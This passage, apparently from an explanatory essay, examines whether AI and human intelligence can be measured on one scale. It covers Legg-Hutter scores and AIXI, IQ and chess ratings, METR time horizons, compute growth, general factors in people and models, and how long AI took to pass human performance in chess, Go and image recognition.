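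- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in the environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment that needs a program ten bits longer than another's counts for 1/1,024 as much. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. A person who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10. A polynomial can fit the same four numbers and give 58 next, but someone who answered 58 on an intelligence test would get the question wrong. Because the weights favour simple environments, an agent that expects simple patterns will do better on average.

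*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Some weighting is unavoidable because there are infinitely many environments, and weighting them equally would give an infinite total. But that doesn't justify a weighting based on Occam's razor, and the choice of weighting matters a great deal.

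Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of one, two and three bits. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A human does fairly well in the simplest environment and badly in the most complex, while a machine does well in all three. A specialist program is perfect in the most complex environment and useless in the other two.

| Environment | Weight | Human | Machine | Specialist |
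|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| **Score** | **Maximum 0.875** | **0.425** | **0.7875** | **0.125** |

The human's score is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.425, and the machine's is 0.9 × 0.875 = 0.7875, which makes the machine 1.85 times as intelligent. A perfect agent would collect the full reward everywhere and score 0.875, just over twice the human's score. An agent ten times as intelligent as this human would need a score of 4.25, which is impossible.

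The real measure also has a maximum, but nobody knows how close people come to it. Legg and Hutter suspect that the human score might not be very high compared with some machine-learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for processing information from human senses. If people scored less than a tenth of the maximum, an agent could be ten times as intelligent by this measure.

Even then, the ratio would mean little, because an agent with no intelligence can score above zero. Some environments pay a reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that acts at random has a positive score. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) mentions a natural choice of weights under which the random agent scores exactly 1/2. Since no agent can reach 1, no agent could then be twice as intelligent as the random one. One could instead count from the random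 agent's score. If that agent scored 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 in the three environments above, its total would be 0.3375. The human would be ahead of it by 0.0875 and the machine by 0.45, so the machine would be about five times as intelligent as the human instead of not quite twice, though neither of them has changed.

A low ceiling on the score also doesn't limit what a machine could do in practice. A machine that only equals the human in A and B but never fails in C would score 0.525, about 24% higher than the human. If C were the design of new medicines, that machine would transform the world. The formula gives little weight to complex environments, however much people care about them.

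### AIXI, the top of the scale

AIXI is the agent that gets the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, with simpler ones more probable. After each observation it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of the environments that predicted the observation best. It then considers every possible course of future events, weighs each by its probability, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore. It investigates its surroundings when it expects the information to increase its later reward, and stops once it has enough information.

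AIXI is the best agent on average, but a specialist can still be better at a particular job. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car that AIXI was driving. AIXI starts with no knowledge about Earth, whereas Google's self-driving system starts with a good deal. Genewein and colleagues therefore think the fair comparison is between a trained model and an AIXI that has seen the same data. A specialised algorithm may still beat AIXI on a limited set of tasks, but AIXI is guaranteed to outperform it once the set is broad enough.

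No computer can run AIXI or calculate anyone's exact Legg-Hutter score, because AIXI's starting probabilities and the score's weights both depend on K. To find K, a computer would have to find the shortest program that produces a given description. However long it waits, some shorter candidates will still be running, and no general method can tell which of them will eventually finish. Even if K were known, AIXI would still have to look ahead through every possible future, which is hopeless in practice.

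The universal intelligence measure and AIXI can both be approximated. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* explains that the score is only asymptotically computable, so estimates can approach its true value, but no finite computation can reach it. A practical test would put an agent through a sample of environments. Algorithms that approximate AIXI improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues report that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for each equal gain in intelligence.

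A program could in principle get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by a simple method, although someone would first have to fill in a table of AIXI's moves. Leike and Hutter show that the program could look up its moves in that table for long enough, then repeat the same action forever. Their version of the score gives less and less weight to more distant rewards, so what happens after the table runs out hardly matters.

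### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program, K, depends on the programming language or, more formally, on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the program. Legg and Hutter treat this as a minor matter because any such machine can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so changing machines changes K by at most that length. An extra 20 bits make little difference to a description that is millions of bits long, but they can change an environment's weight in the score by a factor of 2^20, or about a million.

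Reversing the weights in the table above changes the order of the agents. With 1/8 for A and 1/2 for C, the human's score falls to 0.275 and the specialist's rises to 0.5, so the narrow program now ranks as more intelligent than the human. The machine still scores 0.7875, which is now 2.9 times the human's score.

Leike and Hutter prove that the choice of reference machine can reduce AIXI's score almost to zero. They describe an environment in which one first move leads to full reward forever and any other leads to none. They arrange for AIXI's usual first move to be a wrong one, and choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight.

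They also build a badly designed AIXI. Its reference machine makes the agent nearly certain that any departure from a fixed routine will end all reward permanently. As long as it expects some reward from the routine, it never tries anything else, so it never discovers its mistake. The routine can be any computable behaviour, including doing nothing. If the Legg-Hutter intelligence score uses the same reference machine, doing nothing gets almost the maximum score. The paper's abstract calls Legg-Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective".

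One could try to rule out such perverse machines as unnatural. Leike and Hutter agree that they are, but could find no satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Requiring a short translation program to and from some standard machine leaves open which machine is standard, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also concludes. This requirement might not even exclude the perverse machines. If the dogmatic AIXI abandons its routine only when it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward, its machine can imitate the original one with about ten extra bits. The translation in the other direction is short whenever the routine is simple, as it is when the routine is to do nothing.

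Leike and Hutter still allow that AIXI may serve as a gold standard for AI. Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the score literally and rely on it mainly for the idea that intelligence is a continuum with an endpoint. That use is reasonable, because the score gives a sense in which one agent could be more intelligent than another without resembling a human. But how many times more intelligent it is depends on conventions that nobody knows how to settle.

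### IQ and chess ratings

Multiplying IQ scores makes less sense than multiplying Legg-Hutter scores. Testers rank people by their results, fit the ranks to a bell curve, and set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. Roughly one person in 2,300 has an IQ of 150 or higher, but a score of 150 doesn't mean that someone is 50% more intelligent than average. Lewis points out that if testers instead set the average at 0 and the standard deviation at 1, the same person would score about 3.3, which by the same reasoning would make them infinitely more intelligent than average.

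An IQ score also ranks someone within a population, and an IQ of 1,000 for a machine would require a far larger population than exists. On the bell curve, even an IQ of 200 would occur only about once in 77 billion people, nearly ten times the number alive. Indexes of AI ability have arbitrary units too. Epoch AI, a research group, combines benchmark results into a single score for each model. It first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7, then changed the scale and gave the same model 150.

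Chess ratings are better in this respect, because they say something definite about results. *General capability* gives the formula. If two players have ratings A and B, and draws are left aside, the probability that the first wins is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B − A) ÷ 400))

A player with a 400-point lead has odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance of winning. A lead of 800 points makes the odds about 100 to one, and 1,200 points 1,000 to one. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so one player can be exactly three orders of magnitude ahead of another in the odds of winning. But a player with twice another's rating isn't twice as good in any sense, because the zero on the rating scale is arbitrary.

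The 800-point lead multiplies the odds of winning one game against a particular opponent, and these odds depend on the rules as well as on the players. If one player is a two-to-one favourite in a single game, the same player wins a best-of-three match with a probability of 20/27, or odds of nearly three to one, even though both players are exactly as skilled as before. In a longer match, the odds would be higher still. Lewis makes the related point that the stronger player wins more reliably at tennis than the stronger team does at football.

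The odds can also grow without limit. The best chess programs never lose to people, but Lewis hesitates to call them infinitely better at chess. They find moves that no person would, but they win mostly because a player at that level has to make a clear mistake to lose, and the programs don't make such mistakes. The best programs draw with one another from the normal starting position, so organisers of computer tournaments start games from unbalanced positions to find out which program is stronger.

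Most tasks aren't contests, so they have no odds of winning to multiply. One could treat each benchmark question as an opponent. A model that gets half the questions right would then have odds of one to one, and a model that gets a third right would have odds of one to two, so the first would be twice as strong. But this only measures strength at answering those questions, and the ratio between the same two models could be quite different on a harder set.

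### The length of tasks

METR's time horizon has a natural unit and a true zero. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's researchers time people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, mostly in software. They then give the tasks to a model, fit a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer, and find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers, mentions a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

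The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks. The ratio of 27 to one compares two amounts of skilled human labour. The model itself may not work for 27 hours, and it can't be trusted with a 27-hour task, since it fails half of them.

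The two figures also come from different tasks. As models improved, METR had to replace and extend its collection because the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). But the growth is hard to attribute to the new tasks. In January, METR (2026) compared its original results with a revised set and found the same long-run trend, a doubling about every seven months since 2019, or a little over threefold a year. By November, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months, which is tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, had already estimated a tenfold annual rate but expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027.

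A small improvement in reliability can make a model's horizon ten times longer. Suppose a task has n steps, one mistake ruins it, and a model gets each step right with probability p. The model completes the task with probability p^n, which is one half when n is log(0.5) ÷ log(p). A model that is right 99% of the time therefore has a horizon of about 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has a horizon of about 693. The second model has a horizon ten times as long, makes a tenth as many mistakes, and is 0.9 percentage points more reliable on each step. All three descriptions are correct, but it isn't obvious that any of them measures the increase in intelligence.

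*General capability* gives a better reason not to read horizons as amounts of ability. METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to the horizon, that one upgrade would have been a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a stricter measure, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, the upgrade would have been 40% as big as all earlier progress, which is still implausible.

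The essay's explanation is that the time people need rises exponentially with difficulty. An adult who knows the times tables answers a multiplication question in a second, while a child who hasn't learned them takes much longer, and a question from a doctoral examination might take the same adult weeks. On this account, equal steps in ability multiply the time by the same factor, for people as well as machines. Task lengths also depend on who METR times. Its own engineers were about ten times faster than outside contractors at tasks taken from METR's code, so the same work could count as a two-hour task or a twelve-minute one.

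Employers pay for time, so multiplying a model's time horizon multiplies something important when the work resembles the work in the tests. But a model's horizon on tasks that a computer can check doesn't carry over to tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

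### Ten times the compute

Effective compute has also been growing about tenfold a year, on the estimate by Genewein and colleagues. They multiply three annual rates:

1.5 (computing power per dollar) × 2.5 (spending on hardware) × 3 (efficiency of algorithms) = 11.25

They round this down to ten and warn that each rate is uncertain. One study they cite puts the gain from algorithms at sixfold, which would make the total 22.5. If tenfold annual growth lasted another decade, effective compute would be ten billion times today's. For every copy of an AI system that can run today, there could then be more copies than there are people.

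The total needs careful interpretation because of the third factor, algorithmic efficiency. Researchers measure it by how much computing power it takes to reach a fixed level of performance, such as the score of a well-known 2012 program at recognising images. A threefold gain means the same ability for a third of the computing power. Even at a more cautious rate of costs falling fourfold a year, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would need less than $1,000 worth in ten years. That enormous economic change could happen without any system becoming more intelligent than the best of today's.

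Using the extra compute to build better systems might still not increase their ability in proportion. Performance has often followed power laws, in which each tenfold increase in compute reduces a model's errors by a constant fraction. If errors fall in proportion to compute^(−0.1), halving them takes 1,024 times as much compute, or about three years of growth at the current rate. By the reasoning about steps above, halving a model's errors could double its horizon from 69 steps to 138, while raising its success rate on each step only from 99% to 99.5%.

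The exponent in that example is invented, and ability could grow much faster. Genewein and colleagues consider anything between linear and exponential growth possible, and even faster growth if AI systems speed up AI research. They also note that giving a brute-force search more computing power fails in nearly every serious domain, even chess. The big gains have come from searching more cleverly, for example by learning which positions are worth examining. A better idea can therefore help more than having a thousand times the hardware, and hardware forecasts can't be used to predict when a person or an AI system will have one.

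### Limits on any superintelligence

An ASI would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, however fast it grows. Genewein and colleagues list limits from physics, logic and complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require. The speed of light limits how fast the parts of a system can communicate. A signal travelling along the Earth's surface takes at least 0.067 seconds to reach the opposite side. For a mind running a million times faster than ours, that would feel like eighteen and a half hours, so a very fast mind would have to be physically compact or have long delays in communication between its parts. Physics also sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, a maximum speed of computation, and a maximum amount of information that a given space and energy can hold.

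An ASI would still need time, materials and energy to build things, and some arrangements of matter are impossible to make with finite resources. It also couldn't calculate everything in advance from first principles, because its measurements would have finite precision and small errors grow in systems like the weather. If the error in a forecast doubled every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 20 days. An ASI would also have to learn from evidence. The theory behind AIXI sets a limit on how little evidence is enough, because no predictor can make fewer mistakes than AIXI's on average across all computable environments.

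Complexity theory describes problems for which even a very large increase in speed helps little. Suppose the only way to solve a problem is to try every combination of n yes-or-no choices. Each additional choice doubles the work, so a computer that is a million times faster can handle only about 20 more choices in the same time. These worst cases are a poor guide to everyday problems, because a cleverer method might avoid most of the search and approximate answers are often good enough. Some of the supposed limits are also unproven. One is based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how quickly the work needed to solve certain logic problems must grow as the problems get larger. Genewein and colleagues cite candidate refutations of this hypothesis that AI systems produced in 2026.

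An ASI with a trillion times our computing power would still face the proven limits of logic. Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, and simple enough for a computer to list, leaves some arithmetical statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. These results apply to general methods, and an ASI could still settle a great many particular questions that people can't.

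Genewein and colleagues concede that we can't tell from these limits whether an ASI could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate of two centuries ago. Curing ageing wouldn't obviously break any law of physics, but testing a treatment might take decades because the people in the trials would age at the normal rate.

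## Can humans and machines be placed on one scale of intelligence?

Humans and machines can only partly be placed on one scale of intelligence. A machine that does every task better than a person ranks above that person on any sensible scale. When each is better at some tasks, the ranking depends on how much each task counts, and no single set of weights is the right one. This is rarely a problem when comparing people, because those who are good at one kind of mental work tend to be good at others. The case for a single scale depends on whether machines' abilities are also correlated, and in the same pattern as people's.

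Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call the idea of a single scale the linear model of intelligence. They point out that forecasts of an intelligence explosion also rely on this model. A curve of intelligence rising exponentially over time needs a vertical axis, which exists only if any two minds can be ranked.

### The general factor in people

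Charles Spearman proposed the g factor in 1904 to explain positive correlations between mental tests, and later researchers found the same correlations in many populations. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that a single component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in people's scores. Values of g from independently built test batteries correlate above 0.95.

The percentage follows from the correlations. If there are n tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the largest component's share of the variance is

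(1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

If ten tests are unrelated, a single factor can explain 10% of the variation in scores, the lowest share possible. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, it explains 55%, which is about what psychologists find. A ranking of people by this factor, called g, is therefore informative, but nearly half of the variation remains unexplained, so two people with the same g can have quite different strengths.

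Psychologists still disagree about what g is. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations between test scores could arise without any general ability if different tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller abilities. For example, if there are a hundred unrelated skills and each test uses fifty of them chosen at random, any two tests share about 25 skills, so their scores have a correlation of about 0.5. Ten such tests produce a "general factor" that accounts for 55% of the variance.

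People can be ranked without settling this dispute, since the correlations exist whatever causes them, but the cause matters when machines are ranked too. If the correlations come from how human brains develop, or from which skills human tests happen to share, there is no reason to expect the same correlations in machines, which are built differently.

### A common factor among AI models

AI models also have a general factor, and it looks stronger than the human one. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a leaderboard on which one company runs the same tests on every model. On 6 July 2026, the leaderboard had complete scores on twelve benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. The benchmarks covered academic knowledge, scientific programming, following instructions and imitations of paid work. Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated,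 and the largest component accounted for 79.4% of the total variance.

Zhu also tested whether the four benchmarks of paid or multi-step work measured something separate. They did not form their own factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance. But when Zhu hid one of these benchmarks and predicted its scores from the other eleven, three factors explained 81% of the variance, compared with 77% for a simple average. Three factors did better than the average with linear prediction methods but worse with methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. A second dimension probably exists, but it improves predictions only slightly over a single number.

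Other studies broadly agree. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. This is weak confirmation because the scores came from the same company's tests. A 2024 study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, which covered 591 models and twelve tests, is a better check. Its common factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

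These figures are not good evidence of a general mental ability, because AI models have improved at nearly everything from one generation to the next. Any two abilities that developers improved over the same years will correlate, however unrelated they are. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged three to twelve because both grow with age, and nobody concludes that a general mental ability explains both.

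Researchers have tried to remove this effect. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor. Adjusting every benchmark for date lowered the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6% (these are shares of the variance the benchmarks have in common, so they differ slightly from the 79.4%). But the true change could be anything from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33. Krakauer made a similar adjustment with 19 models and five benchmarks, and the share fell from 90% to 77%. A large common factor therefore seems to remain, though both adjustments also remove some real differences in ability, since later models really are better.

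What remains of the common factor could still come from scale and shared training. Within any one year, some companies spend far more on computing than others, and their bigger models do better on tests of all kinds. In Ilić and Gignac's study, a model's size explained about a quarter of the variation in the common factor. Developers also train on much the same text from the internet and work to improve scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Nothing like this last influence affects the human figures, because people are not selected over generations to do well on IQ tests.

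Krakauer's title refers to a fall in the factor's share to 64% after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. The fall may be real, but it is based on four models. He also reports that after he removes the common factor from five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, and he takes this as evidence of specialisation beneath the general factor. But the negative correlations are mostly a result of the arithmetic. When five benchmarks count about equally towards a factor, the remainders of a model's five scores must add up to nearly zero, so the remaining correlations must average about −0.25 whatever the models are like, and his average −0.24. The correlations that stay positive are more informative, because they suggest that competition mathematics goes with doctoral-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

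Even if both general factors are real, they rank humans and machines separately and don't provide a joint ranking. An IQ test is useful because people's scores correlate with many abilities that it doesn't test. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that language models already score above the human average on such tests, but that nobody should infer from this that the models have those other abilities.

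A general factor also doesn't reflect abilities that everyone has. Nearly all adults can remember in the evening what they were told that morning, so a test of this would produce almost identical scores. It would contribute almost nothing to g, and psychologists have little reason to include it. But GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories in the assessment by Hendrycks and colleagues. Machines may therefore be weakest at abilities that psychologists have never needed to measure in order to rank people.

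### Jagged profiles

AI systems in 2026 are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. Genewein and colleagues report that during the year AI systems translated Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux and drafted repairs for them. No person could do either that quickly. Yet models failed METR's exercise in designing AI evaluations, a job that skilled researchers do routinely.

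Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum, but they accept that a real system's abilities may be jagged compared with people's, stronger in some areas and weaker in others. These views are compatible because uneven abilities can still be averaged, and two systems with the same average can have very different strengths and weaknesses.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that the choice of average is arbitrary. To build a scale, someone would have to divide mental work into types of task, decide how much each type counts, score a system on all of them and combine the scores. They argue that whatever number results, such as 3.56, another model about as plausible would give a very different one. Human intelligence has no special standing as the reference point either, since apes presumably have some general intelligence despite being bad at spelling. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre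 raises a related worry that abilities may correlate quite differently in AI than in people.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is philosophical, and they don't construct the rival scales or show how much the results would differ. How much the argument proves depends on which scales are plausible. A scale that made spelling half of all intelligence would be implausible as well as arbitrary, and all the plausible scales may give the same result for some comparisons. Chilson and Schwitzgebel concede one such comparison when they say that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

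### Specialised humans and speed of learning

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a February 2026 position paper co-written by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, challenges the idea of a single scale by arguing that human intelligence is not general. In its account, evolution made people good at what survival required, such as walking, seeing and planning, and they can't perceive most of what they are bad at. One example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, who would lose to a program that is not especially hard to write. On this view, Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and "human level" describes one uneven set of abilities among many.

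Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had objected to this position in December 2025. They argued that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. The paper replies that people never have enough of these, so in practice they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, because Hassabis and Musk are describing a brain without those limits. The paper's claim is more relevant to a comparison with real machines, which also have limits.

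The paper also appeals to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which proves that every learning method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. It follows that no method is best at everything. But most of the problems in that average have no pattern to learn, and the theorem doesn't rule out a method that is best on nearly all the problems people care about. Another argument is that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each task if it spread that energy over endlessly many. This assumes that learning one task doesn't help with another, yet the paper acknowledges that training on several tasks can help when they share a structure, although it can also do harm when they conflict.

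It proposes replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could learn to outperform people at anything they can do, and to do useful tasks that they can't. Testers would measure how quickly it learns new skills instead of checking which skills on a list it already has. This is an advantage because no list of skills can be complete, and developers can train a system for whatever is on the list.

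Comparing learning speeds doesn't produce a single scale. A system could learn languages quickly and physical skills slowly, so someone would still have to decide how much each kind of learning counts. Speed can also be measured by time or by amount of practice. A program that plays a million games against itself in the time a person takes to play a few can learn the game sooner while learning far less from each game. The paper leaves "useful" undefined and says the choice of definition hardly affects its argument, but the definition would affect any score because it determines which tasks are in the test. The paper reports no experiments, so whether learning speeds correlate better than skills do remains untested.

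### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, turns the complaint about weights into mathematics. The paper treats "is an AGI" as incomplete, like "is to the left". A complete statement would be that an agent is an AGI relative to a family of tasks, a probability for each task, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of computing, time and other resources. The agent must then satisfy nine conditions. One of them, breadth, requires that

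P(score on a random task ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

where θ is the pass mark and δ is the share of failures allowed. Others concern learning, transfer from one task to another, robustness, the use of tools and so on.

Majumdar's main theorem is that the same agent can be an AGI under one probability distribution over tasks and not under another. The proof uses two extreme distributions, one consisting entirely of a task the agent does well and the other entirely of a task it does badly. AlphaGo would pass for breadth under the first kind if the only task were Go. The proof deals with pass marks and doesn't separately check conditions such as transfer, but a suitably chosen agent would presumably meet them. The result is correct in substance and not very surprising. It shows that an AGI claim needs a stated set of tasks, which Morris, Hendrycks and Burnell and their colleagues already try to supply, but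 not that reasonable sets of tasks would lead to different verdicts.

Another theorem bears on that question, but Majumdar overstates it, writing in the abstract that "arbitrarily small" changes in the probabilities can stop an agent from being an AGI. The proof moves some probability onto a task that the agent fails, and the amount moved has to exceed δ. If an AGI may fail 5% of tasks, this means a shift of more than 5%. A smaller shift is enough only for an agent already close to the limit, such as one that fails 4% of tasks, which would lose its status after a shift of just over 1%. An agent well within the limit is therefore fairly secure against small disagreements about which tasks matter.

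Majumdar also argues that no program could correctly certify, for every possible agent, whether it is an AGI, for reasons similar to those behind Turing's result on the halting problem. This limits what can be guaranteed, but someone who has settled on the tasks can still test a system by drawing a few thousand of them at random and estimating how often it fails.

### When one system is better at everything

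There is a reply to all these objections that doesn't require anyone to agree on weights. Suppose that system A scores aᵢ on task i, system B scores bᵢ, and the task has weight wᵢ. The difference between their overall scores is

w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

If A is better than B on every task, A ranks higher under any weights, as long as none is negative. But if B is better at even one task, a scale that puts nearly all the weight on that task ranks B higher. Similarly, a theorem of Majumdar's shows that a single agent's average score under the least favourable distribution of tasks equals its score on its worst task.

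Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order because it orders some pairs but not others. The scores below are invented.

| | Mathematics | Writing | Remembering last month | Average, equal weights | Average, memory counting half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 50 | 50 | 90 | 63 | 70 |
| Jagged AI | 95 | 80 | 20 | 65 | 54 |
| Later AI | 98 | 90 | 95 | 94 | 95 |

Whether the jagged AI is more intelligent than the person depends on how much weight memory is given, while the later AI is more intelligent than both under any weighting. This is why it is much harder to say whether a system has reached human level than whether it is superintelligent. If ASI is defined as superhuman ability at every task, an ASI ranks above people under any weighting, but definitions of AGI that require only "most" tasks don't determine where an AGI ranks relative to people.

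Most definitions of ASI require it to outperform people on "virtually all" tasks, so people could still do better on a few. If an ASI leads by 10 points out of 100 on nearly every task and trails by the full 100 on the rest, those exceptions would need more than one eleventh of the total weight for people to score higher overall. Few people would give them that much weight, but someone who did could reasonably deny that the ASI was more intelligent.

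The general factor determines how many pairs a partial order can rank. If ten abilities were unrelated, and each of two systems were equally likely to be better at any one of them, the chance that either system would be better at all ten is one in 512. Strong correlations between the abilities raise that chance considerably. Two AI models several generations apart can often be ranked, since the later one is better at nearly everything, but a person and a current AI model can't be, because their strengths come from different sources.

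A partial order also doesn't measure distance, so even when it ranks the later AI above the person, "slightly above" and "far above" have no meaning within it.

### How wide is the human range?

The forum discussion *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* explains that how widely human intelligence varies affects how much time people will have between AI that can change the economy and AI that can threaten their existence.

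Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the range of human intelligence is tiny. His 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* describes a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein all close to the left-hand end. In his view, people think of the last two as opposite extremes because they deal only with other people, while a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two apart. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he suggested that the genetic differences between them are minor adjustments. When Yudkowsky showed this diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said that it seemed wrong and that Einstein should be far to the right.

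Yudkowsky and Hofstadter may have been talking about different things. Yudkowsky writes that the distance is small "in the space of brain designs", which is a claim about how brains are built. Hofstadter's objection makes more sense as a claim about what people achieve. A small difference in design can make a large difference in achievement, so both claims can be true.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that human achievement varies widely. In a 1957 study, the best scientists in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, about a third of the entrants scored zero, while someone scored 100. AI Impacts acknowledges that some of this gap must come from training and motivation rather than intelligence. But the people in these examples had already chosen science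 or mathematics, so a comparison of everyone would probably show an even wider range.

AI Impacts also explains why similar brains don't imply similar abilities. Breaking one random part can ruin a machine while leaving its design almost unchanged. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, so human intelligence would vary a good deal even if improving on the best human brain were extremely hard. The variation among people therefore reveals little about how hard it is to build an AI better than all of them.

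### How long machines took to cross it

AI Impacts took a more direct approach and looked at how long AI took to get from a human beginner's level to the best human's on several tasks.

| Task | Reached beginner level | Passed the best human level | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 years |
| Recognising objects in photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

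For chess, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures the 49 years from a 1957 program with an estimated rating of about 800, typical of a beginner, to Rybka, which was rated 2902 in 2006, when the best human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2851. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but winning one short match doesn't show that a player is stronger overall. Ending the period with that match would still give forty years. The early rating comes from a published graph with no stated source, and the programs and people were rated on different lists, so none of the figures is exact.

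The dates for Go are less certain because the early programs didn't play in tournaments and so had no ratings. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relied on informed guesses for those programs. The end date is firmer, since AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and by October a new version was winning 89 games in 100 against the one that had beaten him.

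Image recognition looks very different, partly because the human baseline is weak. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) concerns a test that allows five guesses at what a photograph shows. The beginners were five volunteers with a median error rate of 19%. The "best human" was the better of two trained annotators, with an error rate of 5.1%. One program reached 15.3% in 2012 and another reached about 4.5% in 2015. Hardly anyone practises this task, so nobody knows how well a gifted person could do after years of training. If such a person could get down to 2%, programs took longer than three years to cross the human range.

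Together, these cases are evidence against the idea that AI must pass quickly through the human range. AI Impacts also reports that AI took more than thirty years to cross that range in draughts, and about twenty to reach a high professional level in the computer game StarCraft. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from the village idiot to Einstein, though he thinks that period was still a short part of the field's history. However, most of these cases are games, which are easy to study because they have ratings but may not be typical.

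AI that takes a long time to rise from beginner level to the level of the best people may still pull far ahead of them soon afterwards. In 2006 the chess program Rybka had a 51-point rating lead over Kasparov, which would make it a 57% favourite in a game, leaving draws aside. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558, which would make it about a 49-to-one favourite against the highest-rated human in history. Programs gained about 43 points a year on the way up from beginner level and about 47 a year after passing the champion, so their rate of progress barely changed. At that pace, a 51-point lead grows in about three years to 200 points, which makes the program a three-to-one favourite. In Go, programs may have gone from beating the best player to being far better in months, if the October version's advantage over its predecessor carried over to games against people.

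In both games, programs took decades to progress from beginner to champion level, but much less time to become so strong that champions had no realistic chance against them. This is because the gap in skill between a beginner and a champion is far larger than the lead a program needs to put a champion in that position. The same could be true of mathematics or engineering. It is less likely in tasks such as image recognition, where people already make few errors and no program can make fewer than zero.

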